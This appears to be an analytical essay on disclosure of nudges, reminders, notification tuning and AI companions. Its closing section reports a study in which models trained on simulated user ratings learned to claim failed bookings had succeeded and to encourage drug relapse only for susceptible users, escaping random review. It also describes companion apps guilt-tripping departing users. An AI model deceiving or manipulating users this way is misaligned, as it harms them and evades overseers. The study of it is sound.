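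Researchers have tested this mostly on defaults, the options that take effect if a person does nothing.

### Defaults that come with a warning

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, asked alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the *New York Times* to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating the treatments someone wants if she becomes too ill to decide. (The article gives the number of participants as both 758 and 1,027.) The form came with answers already ticked for five treatments, such as dialysis and a feeding tube. The ticked answers, assigned at random, favoured either comfort or prolonging life. Some participants learned about this before they began and others only afterwards. Everyone then filled in the form again, this time with no answers already ticked.

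| What participants knew when they chose | Chose comfort when the form favoured comfort | Chose comfort when the form favoured prolonging life | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the default | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| Told beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| Told afterwards, choosing again on a blank form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

The default still worked on people who knew about it, but the advance warning may have cost it about two-fifths of its effect.

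The warning also said that other participants had received the opposite answers, so nobody had much reason to read the ticks as a recommendation. Levy's argument that defaults are a kind of advice therefore can't easily explain the effect that remained. Part of that effect carried over to the blank form, and Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the ticks may have changed how people thought about the choice. People may also have been too lazy to reconsider, or wanted to be consistent.

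In 2016, Floor Kroese and colleagues moved healthier snacks next to the till in railway station shops and, in one condition, put up a sign explaining why. They found no evidence that the sign changed the effect of moving the snacks, though customers in a hurry may not have read it.

In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues gave 214 students in Rotterdam 10 euros each and asked how much of it they would give to a climate fund. Students who saw no default gave 1.67 euros on average, and those who saw an unexplained default of 8 euros gave 3.24. The average was 2.49 when a note warned that the default might influence their decision, 2.92 when it said the default was meant to encourage higher contributions, and 2.85 when it said both.

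The four groups with a default didn't differ significantly from one another, and the notes didn't make students measurably angrier. But each group had only 39 to 46 students. By a common rule of thumb, a comparison between groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.90 euros. The default's effect was 1.57 euros, so the experiment could easily have missed a large reduction in that effect.

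### What the pooled results add

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 117 effects from 23 publications, so it can detect smaller differences than a single experiment can. When the outcome was a choice, disclosed nudges did slightly better than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. That advantage is doubtful, because it disappeared when the researchers looked only at experiments that included a group without any nudge. Two of the corrections for publication bias also reduced it to about zero, though a third raised it to 0.40.

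Some of the disclosures also asked people to help the researchers. A similar problem affects *Defaults at Work* (Celis, Dirix and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in a Belgian office. Each night the lead researcher raised the adjustable desks to standing height. The share of observations in which staff were standing rose from 1.82% to 4.93% in the first phase, when nobody had explained the desks, and to 11.25% in a later phase, after an email had explained them. By then, signs on the desks were also asking staff to leave them raised, and staff had already experienced the raised desks once, so the increase can't be credited to openness alone.

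The evidence that disclosure seldom destroys a default's effect is stronger than the evidence that disclosure helps. In the literature review *Transparency and nudging*, Michaelsen (2024) similarly finds that the results are fairly consistent, but that conceptual and methodological problems limit what anyone can conclude from them.

### Telling people about an AI message

The simplest disclosure for an AI message is a label saying that a machine wrote it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some read that a human expert had, and some read nothing about the author. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100.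 The labels made no significant difference to this increase, although most participants believed them.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, also tested telling users what the AI was trying to do. In their experiment, 1,500 British adults each discussed a policy with a chatbot instructed to win them over with facts and not to reveal that goal. One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent notice that they were talking to an AI, and a third saw the same notice, the chatbot's instructions and a warning that it was "instructed to change your opinion". Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the first group and 13.1 in the second, but only 6.3 in the third.

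People learned almost nothing new from the plain notice, since at least 98% of every group knew they were talking to a chatbot. They did learn something from the instructions. People who saw them reported arguing back more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier, so irritation is unlikely to explain the whole drop. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured these reactions after the change in opinion, so they can't show that arguing back caused the change.

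The results also don't show which part of the disclosure mattered. Learning that a chatbot has instructions to hide its aim might make anyone suspicious, but an ordinary reminder would have no such instructions to disclose.

A warning about tailoring had much less effect. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which 666, 432 and 669 participants rated how persuasive they found political advertisements. Some advertisements were matched to the participant's openness to experience, a personality trait, and some of these came with a pop-up saying that the style appeared "tailored to appeal to you". Participants rated tailored advertisements as more persuasive than untailored ones, with or without the pop-up.

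Carrella and colleagues' conclusion that the warnings made no meaningful difference seems too strong for their third study. The pop-up lowered ratings by 0.06 on a five-point scale, and the advantage of tailoring was 0.17. They treated any change below about 0.13 as negligible, even though 0.13 is most of that advantage.

The researchers suggest that some people may have taken the pop-up as confirmation that the advertisement suited them. Participants also knew that the tailoring used their survey answers, and other research has found that people object more when a company infers such facts from their behaviour. An assistant infers from users' behaviour the hours when they give in, so disclosing that might provoke a stronger reaction.

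### From defaults to reminders

Defaults are a poor model for the five test prompts. Someone can read a warning about a default, do nothing, and still end up with the pre-selected option. A reminder has to get the user to act, and if a long explanation makes her put the phone down, she may miss the chance. Disclosure could therefore weaken a prompt more than it weakens a default.

The existing experiments can't settle this, because defaults account for 103 of the 117 effects in the meta-analysis. Only one effect is in the category that would include reminders, help with self-regulation. The disclosed version did 0.05 standard deviations worse there, a difference that could easily be chance. The only two effects from field settings come from *Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away* (Cheung and colleagues, 2019), where disclosing three kinds of food nudge over seven weeks made almost no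 difference.

The purposes that researchers disclosed also matter. Many people want to protect the climate and eat better, and the ticks on the advance directives were assigned at random, so they served nobody's interest. "We earn a commission if you order" is a less welcome explanation. In the experiments described here, researchers also never told people why a message had reached them at a particular moment, which is the main thing the curry prompt hides.

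People also read disclosures more carefully in experiments than in everyday use. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed theirs for at least ten seconds before participants could continue, far longer than most people spend on a phone notification. They warn that the effect may weaken as people get used to such notices, and a user whose assistant writes every day would see them often and could learn to ignore them.

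### What a surviving or vanishing effect proves

If the runner reads and believes the full explanation of the curry prompt but orders as often as before, the prompt didn't depend on her ignorance. She may just like the curry, or she may be too tired to cook, whatever she knows about the timing. Knowing about an influence may not help someone resist it, just as measuring the two equal lines in a familiar optical illusion doesn't stop them from looking unequal. The streak prompt can also put pressure on someone who understands it completely. An effect that persists after disclosure therefore isn't caused by concealment, but it could still be caused by pressure, inertia or exhaustion.

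Showing that the prompt would still have worked doesn't clear the sender either. If a company deliberately hides its commission from the runner, those who think manipulation lies in the attempt can object even if she would have ordered knowing about it.

If she stops ordering, she may have used the explanation to make a better decision, which would mean the earlier prompts worked because they left those facts out. She may also have stopped because she resented being told, or she may not have read to the end.

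Disclosing an influence can even strengthen it. Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022) report in *Transparent by choice* that people complied more with online defaults when whoever set them volunteered a disclosure. This may be because candour earns trust. If so, a company could volunteer the harmless part of its reasons ("We noticed you've had a long day"), leave out the commission, and sell more curry than if it had explained nothing. A prompt passes the disclosure test only if the explanation includes the facts the user would most want to know.

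### An experiment with the run and curry prompts

An experimenter could separate these explanations by running the same test on both prompts. She would randomly assign users to one of four groups: no prompt, the original prompt, the original with an irrelevant note, or the original with the true reasons for sending it. The irrelevant note, perhaps about changing the notification sound, would be as long as the true reasons. Users would have to stay in one group throughout, because anyone who had learned the timing rule would still know it after switching groups.

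For the curry prompt, the experimenter would again count only evenings when users had said that morning that they meant to cook. The results might look like these invented figures:

| Version | Went for a run | Ordered curry after planning to cook |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 30% | 20% |
| Original prompt | 45% | 50% |
| Original with an irrelevant note | 43% | 46% |
| Original with the true reasons | 44% | 28% |

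The irrelevant note makes both prompts slightly less effective because it lengthens the message. Giving the reasons for the curry prompt reduces its effect by 18 points more than adding the note does. A general dislike of being given reasons doesn't explain this, because the run prompt does no worse with its reasons than with the note. The curry prompt's original effect was 30 points, so more than half of it depended on users not knowing the reasons.

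Users who order less after the disclosure might still be punishing the company for its commission. To check, the experimenter could offer some of them the same curry at the same price through a service that pays the company nothing. If orders recover, these users still wanted the dinner, but the disclosure had put them off the company. The experimenter should also disclose the timing rule to one group and the commission to another, to avoid the difficulty Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had with their combined disclosure.

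When the user is told the true reasons for the curry prompt, 8 points of its effect remain. Convenience may explain them, and the experimenter could test this by adding a second button that opens a recipe just as quickly. Tiredness may also explain them. To test that, the experimenter could send the fully explained prompt on randomly chosen evenings and see whether it works only after exhausting days. If it does, the prompt would be exploiting the user's tiredness even though it discloses its reasons.

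The two prompts need very different numbers of users. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two percentages that average p, both written as decimals, each group needs roughly

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

If each user contributes one evening, detecting the curry prompt's fall from 46% to 28% takes about 115 people per group, while detecting a five-point fall for the run prompt takes about 1,600. Showing that a prompt depends heavily on concealment is therefore much easier than showing that an honest one doesn't depend on it at all.

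## Do people want the prompts they get, and what does repetition cost them?

People may not want a prompt even if it still works when fully explained, and one they welcome at first may annoy them by the sixth week. Most of the evidence comes from simpler messages than an AI assistant writes, such as texts from banks, suggestions from fitness apps and e-mails from charities.

### Reminders to save

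Karlan, McConnell and colleagues (2010), in *Getting to the Top of Mind*, worked with banks in Bolivia, Peru and the Philippines. The customers in the study had recently opened accounts for saving towards a goal. Each bank randomly chose some of them to receive monthly reminders, by text message in Bolivia and the Philippines and by letter in Peru.

Customers who received reminders saved about 6% more in those accounts, though this result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. They were also 3 percentage points more likely to reach their goal, from a starting level of 55% according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organization that promotes such trials.

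Karlan and colleagues attribute the effect to limited attention. People deciding what to spend today tend to overlook large, irregular expenses such as school fees, and a reminder makes them think of those expenses. The results from Peru, where customers had labelled their accounts with what they were saving for, support this explanation. Letters that mentioned the customer's own goal raised savings by an estimated 16%, while letters that left it out had no detectable effect. Some customers received a photograph of their goal when they opened the account, or a piece of a jigsaw puzzle of the goal after each deposit. Neither gift raised savings, perhaps because neither arrived when the customer had a deposit to make.

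The run prompt might therefore work better if it mentioned the runner's goal. "You usually run on Tuesdays" describes her habit but leaves out that she said in June she wanted to run more.

But these customers had all chosen to save. In the Philippines, only 23% of the people who were offered the account opened one, and the trial can't show how the others would have felt about a monthly text. The researchers also didn't measure customers' whole finances, so customers may have moved some of the extra money from another account or borrowed to make up for it.

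In a separate trial, reminders got a response without achieving their purpose. According to preliminary results in Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Text Message Reminders on Savings in Peru*, customers who received texts used their accounts more often, even six months after the texts stopped, but their savings didn't rise. If the bank had counted only transactions, the reminders would have looked successful.

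Sending more reminders doesn't necessarily help. The 2016 version of *Getting to the Top of Mind* reports no evidence that an extra reminder to customers who were late with a deposit had any effect beyond that of the regular one. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomized trials, noted in its summary of the Bolivian results that reminders might lose their effect over time.

### Randomizing every message

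Researchers have to measure a prompt's effect repeatedly to find out whether it is wearing off. The HeartSteps trial did this with a phone app that suggested short walks. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, a later analysis of the data, describes how 37 adults wore activity trackers for 42 days. Users picked up to five times a day at which the app would randomly either send a suggestion or send nothing. It always sent nothing if the person was unavailable, for instance because they were already walking.

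Researchers call this a micro-randomized trial. A conventional trial would have split the 37 people into two groups of about 18, which is too few for a reliable comparison. In HeartSteps, each person could face 210 random decisions, five a day for 42 days, or 7,770 for the whole group. Researchers could compare how far people walked in the half hour after a suggestion with how far they walked when the app had randomly sent nothing. These occasions are less informative than 7,770 separate people would be, but they let researchers compare each user with herself.

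Because the app kept randomizing until the last day, the researchers could also estimate the effects in the first and sixth weeks separately. Predrag Klasnja and colleagues reported in 2019 that the suggestions increased walking at first but had less effect as the trial went on.

Fading could mean people had stopped reading the messages or grown tired of them. It could also mean they had begun to walk without being told, so a suggestion no longer made a difference. The occasions when no suggestion was sent can help separate these explanations. If people walk more and more on those occasions, they may have formed a habit. If they walk no more than before, they are probably ignoring the suggestions. Neither result shows whether people were glad to get the suggestions. Interviews could show this, and *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the plan for a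 year-long successor to HeartSteps, includes interviews at the end.

Other trials of well-timed prompts have had mixed results. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity* (2026), a systematic review, found that steps increased soon after a prompt in four micro-randomized trials and did not change in three. An immediate increase can exaggerate the benefit, because someone who walks at three o'clock may skip the walk she would have taken at six. Daily totals avoid this problem. Across four conventional trials, the review estimated an increase of 534 steps a day, but the uncertainty range ran from 79 fewer steps to 1,147 more.

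### The cost to people who don't respond

Everyone who receives a reminder has to deal with it, including those it doesn't help. In *The hidden costs of nudging*, Damgaard and Gravert (2018) studied this burden with DanChurchAid, a Danish charity. In the first experiment, described in the paper's 2016 version, the charity e-mailed 17,391 past donors to ask for money. A week later, it sent a reminder to half of them, leaving out anyone who had already donated or unsubscribed.

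| Response | One e-mail | One e-mail and a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Donated | 30 people (0.35%) | 46 people (0.53%) |
| Unsubscribed | 186 people (2.14%) | 318 people (3.67%) |

The group sent reminders had 16 more donors and 132 more unsubscriptions, or about eight unsubscriptions for each additional donor. The increase in donors could plausibly be chance, but the increase in unsubscriptions almost certainly isn't. Some people may have already meant to leave the list and used the second e-mail to do so, but they still didn't want the charity's messages.

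Damgaard and Gravert then estimated what the messages cost the recipients. They assumed that people weigh the annoyance of future e-mails against the chance that one will prompt a donation they would be glad to make. In the 2016 version, each reminder cost a person who didn't donate the equivalent of $2.35, while the charity gained 18 cents per recipient. In the 2018 version, they concluded that ignoring the hidden costs would overstate the benefit to donors tenfold.

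The estimate of $2.35 seems high. At that rate, monthly e-mails would cost someone $28 a year, yet fewer than one person in 200 unsubscribed after a typical mailing in the second experiment. The model assumes that everyone notices every message, but many people probably ignored the e-mails at almost no cost. The experiments are better evidence that the cost exists than of its size.

A more direct approach is to ask people what they would pay. Allcott and Kessler did this in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (2019) for home energy reports, which compare a household's energy use with that of others. After sending some introductory reports, the researchers gave recipients a price list to measure how much they valued getting more. One line on such a list might offer a choice between more reports with $1 and no more reports with $3. Someone who chooses the reports values them at $2 or more. Another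 line might offer more money with the reports than without them, and anyone who still turns down the reports would pay to avoid them. One of the choices typically takes effect, so people have a reason to answer honestly.

Allcott and Kessler found that the reports did more good than harm, but that the usual evaluations overstated the gain because they ignored the downsides for recipients, which can include guilt and the time it takes to save energy. In an abstract of their working paper, they put the overstatement at a factor of 3.7. They also estimated that using predictions to choose which households get the reports would double the gain.

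The same error can make a useless prompt look valuable. In the invented figures for the run prompt, 30% of users run without it and 45% run with it. Suppose, as in the interruption rule, that a run caused by the prompt is worth 10 to the user and that receiving each message is worth −2.

| What the company counts | Calculation for 100 users | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Every run that follows a prompt | 45 × 10 | 450 |
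| Only the extra runs | 15 × 10 | 150 |
| The extra runs, minus the cost of 100 messages | 150 − 200 | −50 |

The first total wrongly includes 30 runs that would have happened without the prompt. The last total shows that the prompt leaves users worse off on average, because it would have to cause at least 20 extra runs to make up for the annoyance. If by the sixth week it causes only five extra runs and the annoyance stays the same, the total falls to −150.

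Some users may like the message even on days when they would have run anyway. A price list would measure that, but counts of runs and unsubscriptions would not.

### Whether a habit shows what a person wants

A price list works less well when a person's answer depends on the time of day. The runner might pay to stop the curry prompt at eight in the morning but pay to receive it at nine in the evening. Her assistant has only her order history, and it treats "your usual" as something she wants.

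Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, but habits and lapses of self-control make that inference less reliable. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tried to measure this effect through an experiment with smartphone users. They paid some participants to use social media less for a limited period. These participants still used it less after the payments ended, which suggests that their earlier use was partly habit.

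The researchers also let some participants set limits on their future screen time, and their use fell substantially. Someone who expects to use her phone exactly as much as she thinks best has no reason to restrict herself in advance. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. A record of someone's use would therefore be a poor guide to what she wants, though still somewhat informative.

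The 31% figure comes from social media, so we can't assume it holds for curry orders, but an experimenter could measure those with a similar method. Suppose the runner orders takeaway ten times a month. The experimenter gives her a switch that lets her block that evening's food suggestions and orders in the morning. If she uses it willingly and her orders fall to six, she may have wanted to prevent up to four of the original ten.

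That would be an upper estimate, because the switch also blocks her on evenings when her plans change for good reasons. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's objection to the idea of an inner rational agent also implies that her morning preference isn't automatically the true one. The experimenter should therefore also ask her the next day whether she was glad she ordered.

A prompt can also create the habit that seems to justify it. Suppose the curry prompt leads to ten extra orders in the spring. By summer, her order history includes more curry, so the assistant estimates a higher chance that she wants it and sends more prompts. A developer could reduce this problem by estimating her habits only from evenings when she received no suggestion. Earlier prompts could still affect what she orders on those evenings, because a habit can outlast whatever started it.

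### Unrequested help from an AI

Messages from an AI assistant may also make people feel that their competence is being challenged, because an offer of help can imply that they need it. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested this in two experiments with full-time workers in the United States. They measured this feeling, called "self-threat", with statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence".

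In the first experiment, 761 people imagined preparing a presentation for a client. Some read that they had asked ChatGPT or a colleague for help, and others read that ChatGPT or a colleague had offered it unasked. The average threat ratings were as follows.

| Source of help | Requested | Unrequested |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 |

People found unrequested help more threatening than requested help, whether it came from a colleague or ChatGPT, but the difference was much larger for the colleague. For ChatGPT, whether the help was requested accounted for less than 1% of the variation in people's ratings. People who read about an unrequested offer from ChatGPT were also less willing to accept it and less likely to say they would use the technology again.

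In the second experiment, with 571 people, the average threat rating was 2.47 when people had requested the help, 2.93 when the assistant offered it and asked permission, and 2.84 when the assistant had already drafted the presentation. The last two ratings didn't differ significantly, so asking "Would you like me to proceed?" didn't make the help noticeably less threatening.

These participants reacted to imagined situations, and the experiments didn't observe whether anyone stopped using an assistant. The wording may have mattered too. "Hey, let me help you with this" implies that the person needs help, which "It's dry until six" does not. Harari and Amir also chose a task on which people's competence is judged. The bedtime prompt might have a similar effect if it reaches the runner while she is struggling with her slides, but a tablet reminder she asked for probably wouldn't.

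People seem more receptive to help with everyday matters. In *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, a field study of 305 people and 23 everyday scenarios, Mihale-Wilson (2025) found that people broadly accepted what she calls soft paternalism but consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own. This differs from Harari and Amir's finding that offering was no better than acting. But people can feel threatened by help without objecting to it, and someone may find an offer mildly insulting yet still prefer it to an assistant that acts without asking. Mihale-Wilson also found that people didn't always see fully autonomous actions as reducing their autonomy, so a company can't assume that users will recognize every loss of control and complain about it.

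Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, report a more favourable result from a system they built to help people whose social media feeds had become repetitive. The system describes a pattern in what the user has been viewing, for example that 75% of it is food and fashion, and suggests a few directions to explore. In a laboratory test, 14 people used this system and 14 used a chat window that waited for them to write first. On a seven-point scale, the first group rated their sense of control at 5.14 and the second at 4.89, a difference that could easily be chance.

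Xie and Qi conclude that users felt no less in control when the AI spoke first. But the study had so few participants that the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about half a point to a gain of about one point. Participants also had to tap a button before the AI said anything, so the system was less proactive than an assistant that texts people. Xie and Qi have e-mail addresses at Xiaohongshu, the social media company whose posts they used in the test.

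In their interviews, one participant who was told what her feed consisted of thought, "yeah, that's right, and I don't want that." She could reject the pattern because the system had described it to her. The curry prompt also refers to a pattern, but only to offer more of the same. In an earlier study with 12 people, nine preferred an assistant that commented after several minutes of browsing to one that waited for a request or one that commented constantly. They wanted the assistant to take more initiative when they were idly browsing and less when they were concentrating, such as when comparing products before a purchase.

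Reactions to repeated messages are harder to study in a single session. In *Having Lunch Now*, Abbas, Wohn and colleagues (2026) gave 12 graduate students an AI coach that contacted them every morning and evening for two weeks. The students sometimes accepted its suggestions or negotiated over them, and sometimes resisted or lost interest. The coach could be rigid, and it promised things it couldn't do. The researchers collected 336 conversations, one for every scheduled check-in, so counting conversations would have missed the resistance.

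### Saying no, and having it remembered

Users can turn off a prompt they don't want only if they can find out how. In *I've Heard the Future of Consumer AI*, Selland (2026) describes trying to turn off Workout Buddy, an Apple feature that talks to people through their headphones while they exercise. He had apparently agreed to it by tapping through a setup screen after an update, and first noticed it when a cheerful voice began praising him at the gym.

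Over his next few workouts, he searched his phone's menus for a way to turn the voice off but couldn't find one, and asking Siri only confused him further. He eventually found the setting in an app on his watch, but it applied to one type of exercise at a time, so after he turned the voice off for weightlifting, it still spoke the next day on the elliptical machine.

This is one irritated user's account, so it can't show how many people had the same trouble. But it shows why the number of people who switch a feature off is an unreliable measure of how many dislike it. Suppose the runner needs five minutes to find the setting, and each unwanted message wastes ten seconds of her time. Searching saves her time only if she expects more than 300 ÷ 10 = 30 further messages. If each message had a button that stopped the series in two seconds, pressing it would save her time even if only one more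 message was coming. A company could therefore make its prompts look more popular by hiding the switch. On the view that manipulation is a form of pressure, making prompts hard to turn off is itself a reason for concern.

Many users may want fewer messages but still want some. In their second experiment, Damgaard and Gravert told one group of past donors that the charity usually wrote about once a month, and another that it would send only one e-mail in the next three months. Of the roughly 14,500 people in each group, 71 unsubscribed in the first and 44 in the second, while donations were almost the same. More than a third of the people who would have left apparently stayed because they expected fewer e-mails. An assistant that only lets users turn reminders on or off will lose users like these or keep annoying them.

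Harari and Amir suggest letting people postpone or mute prompts and choose how much initiative an assistant takes with each kind of task. They haven't tested whether these controls make unrequested help less threatening, but the controls would at least give users more ways to refuse.

The refusal also has to last. Vargas (2026), in *Every app on my phone has decided I need AI*, complains that software that promises to understand people can't remember when they have said no. An assistant that remembers what someone orders for dinner should be able to remember a refusal too. Knowing what the refusal covers is harder. When the runner dismisses the curry prompt, she may mean that she isn't hungry tonight, that she doesn't want food suggestions on work nights, or that she never wants them. If the assistant always assumes the narrowest meaning, she will have to refuse again every evening, but if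 it assumes the broadest, it may drop a message she likes because she was busy once. It could ask her which she means, as long as it asks only once and keeps to her answer.

The controls also need to let people turn off one kind of prompt and keep the others. Some donors who unsubscribed from DanChurchAid's e-mails kept giving in other ways, but they gave less than before. The runner would be worse off than those donors if one switch controlled everything her assistant sent, because she could stop the streak messages only by giving up the reminder to take her tablets.

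## What happens to prompts that are tuned to get a response

Companies can record users' responses automatically, so systems that learn which prompts to send rely mostly on that data. How far such a system drifts towards messages like the curry prompt depends on what counts as a success and how freely the system can change the message.

### How Duolingo chose its reminders

The language-learning app Duolingo sends its users daily reminders to practise. In *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (2020), Duolingo researchers Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles explained how software chose the wording. Staff had written templates, and each day the software picked one for each learner. A reminder counted as a success if the learner finished a lesson within two hours.

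"Bandit" refers to slot machines. A gambler facing a row of them has to find out which one pays best without wasting too much money on the others. Duolingo had the same problem with its templates.

Success rates alone would have been misleading. As andymakes points out in a summary of the system, some templates suit only learners in a particular situation, such as those about to lose a streak. People with streaks practise nearly every day anyway, so almost any message to them will seem to work. Yancey and Settles therefore compared the success rate when a template was sent with the rate when the learner could have received it but got a different one:

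score = (rate when sent − rate when not sent) ÷ rate when not sent

In an invented example, 40.4% of learners with a streak practise after a streak warning, and 40% practise after some other message. The warning's score is the difference divided by the second rate, or 0.4 ÷ 40 = 0.01. A plain "Time for Spanish" reminder can go to anyone, and 20.8% practise after it, compared with 20% after another message, so it scores 0.8 ÷ 20 = 0.04. The streak warning has almost twice the success rate, but the plain reminder does more to increase practice.

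A message also works less well on someone who saw it recently. The software allows for this by subtracting a penalty that fades with time:

adjusted score = score − g × 0.5^(d ÷ h)

Here g is the penalty at full strength, d is the number of days since the learner last received that template, and h is the number of days the penalty takes to halve. If g is 0.035 and h is 14, the plain reminder's score drops from 0.04 to about 0.007 the day after she sees it, which puts it below a streak warning she hasn't seen for months. Two weeks after she saw it, its score is back up to 0.0225. The software then picks a template at random, giving higher-scoring ones better odds, so that it keeps collecting data on the lower-scoring ones too.

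In a live test, this method increased Duolingo's daily users by 0.5% and new-user retention by 2% compared with a strong existing method.

A finished lesson is a better measure than a tap, because most people who install the app want to learn a language. But a reminder that only moves a lesson from nine o'clock to seven can score as well as one that adds a lesson. The reward also doesn't measure how the message made the learner feel, or any effect it had on people who didn't respond. Duolingo wrote in a blog post that people who swipe a reminder away have "probably felt a bit guilty". The formula has no penalty for guilt, and guilt that leads to a lesson raises the score.

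The penalty for repetition exists because repeated messages lose their effect, though it may look considerate. If a template upset people but still worked every day, there would be no reason to pause it.

Some of Duolingo's wording resembles the streak prompt. The games-industry site Deconstructor of Fun reproduces one notification warning that it would be "a bummer to lose that 36 day streak" and another in which a cartoon character complains that his apprentice is ignoring him. The site approves of these characters because they make a company's reminder feel like one from "someone I know expecting me to show up". It also recommends varying the emotional hooks, since people tire of "the same nerve, hit too often". Learners know the character is a cartoon, so few are deceived, but the messages are still meant to make them feel that somebody is waiting.

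Companies can tune the timing of prompts in the same way. In *Is now a good time?*, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to decide when Twitter should send notifications, and more users stayed in a test on the live service. The drawback they describe is that too many messages may lead people to turn notifications off, which is the part of users' annoyance that also hurts Twitter.

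Duolingo's software could choose only among messages that staff had written and could be asked to defend. A message written by a language model may reach the user without anyone having read it.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps let people chat with an AI friend, partner or fictional character. Many earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so longer conversations are worth more to them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how these apps reply when a user says she is leaving. In their three sets of chatbot conversations, users typed a farewell in 12% to 23% of conversations, and more often in long ones. A farewell signals to the app that it is about to lose the user's attention.

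The researchers collected six companion apps' replies to farewells, 200 from each app. No real users took part, although the abstract describes the messages as "real farewells". GPT-4o held a short conversation with each companion, and the researchers then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people classified the replies and agreed almost every time.

They found emotional manipulation in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's. The average for these five apps is 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none in 200 replies, and including it lowers the average to 31.2%. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that she was hurting the companion, hinted at something she would miss, demanded an answer, or described the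 companion holding her back. A few continued as if she hadn't said goodbye.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of these replies by having 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye, and receive either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies. In a later experiment, another 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated, out of 100, how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

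| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time spent | Inclination to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
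| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the plain farewell. The "one more thing" hook drew about 16 times as many messages, though the figure in the abstract is "up to 14×". In another experiment, the hook worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so it didn't depend on a long relationship.

The hook kept people talking by making them curious, and the other replies did so partly by making them angry. People didn't stay because they enjoyed the conversation. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the person said again that they were leaving. Many said it politely, as if they might hurt the chatbot's feelings, and one wrote "You can't stop me". A company that measured engagement by counting messages would include all of these.

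A weakness of the experiment is that the researchers told participants when to say goodbye. Participants who stayed another minute weren't going against their own decision to leave, as someone who needs to sleep might be.

The most troubling result is how uneven the backlash was. People who read the arm-grabbing or needy replies were much more inclined to leave the app. People who read the hook rated it as more manipulative than a plain farewell but were no more inclined to leave. A system rewarded for replies and penalized for lost customers would therefore learn to drop clumsy tactics like "I exist solely for you" and keep the most effective one, "one more thing".

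The audit can't show why the apps produced these messages. Flourish's record fits the idea that a company's aims explain the difference, but Flourish is only one app and differs from the others in several ways. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chatted with popular characters, and a line about grabbing someone's arm may come from the conventions of role-play fiction. Researchers have to tune the prompts themselves to find out whether tuning produces manipulation.

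### What models learn from users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on ratings from simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to behave safely. The model replied to thousands of users played by other language models, which rated the replies. The researchers then trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

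In one setting, users asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave bad ratings when the assistant admitted it. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to discourage users from travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The forecast in the run prompt is similar, but here the assistant mentioned the weather because it couldn't make the booking.

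In another setting, simulated users talked about personal problems, and some wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to give it. Williams and colleagues then had only 2% of users reward encouragement and the rest reward sound advice. The model learned to tell the two groups apart by their descriptions, and it encouraged the susceptible users while advising the others properly.

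The ratings explain why. A model that gave everyone the harmful reply would please 2% of users and displease 98%. A model that gave it only to the 2% would please everyone. Personalization made the harmful behaviour profitable, and it also made it hard to notice. If a reviewer reads 100 conversations chosen at random, the chance that none of them involves a susceptible user is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

and even if she finds one or two, the other 98 or so will look fine.

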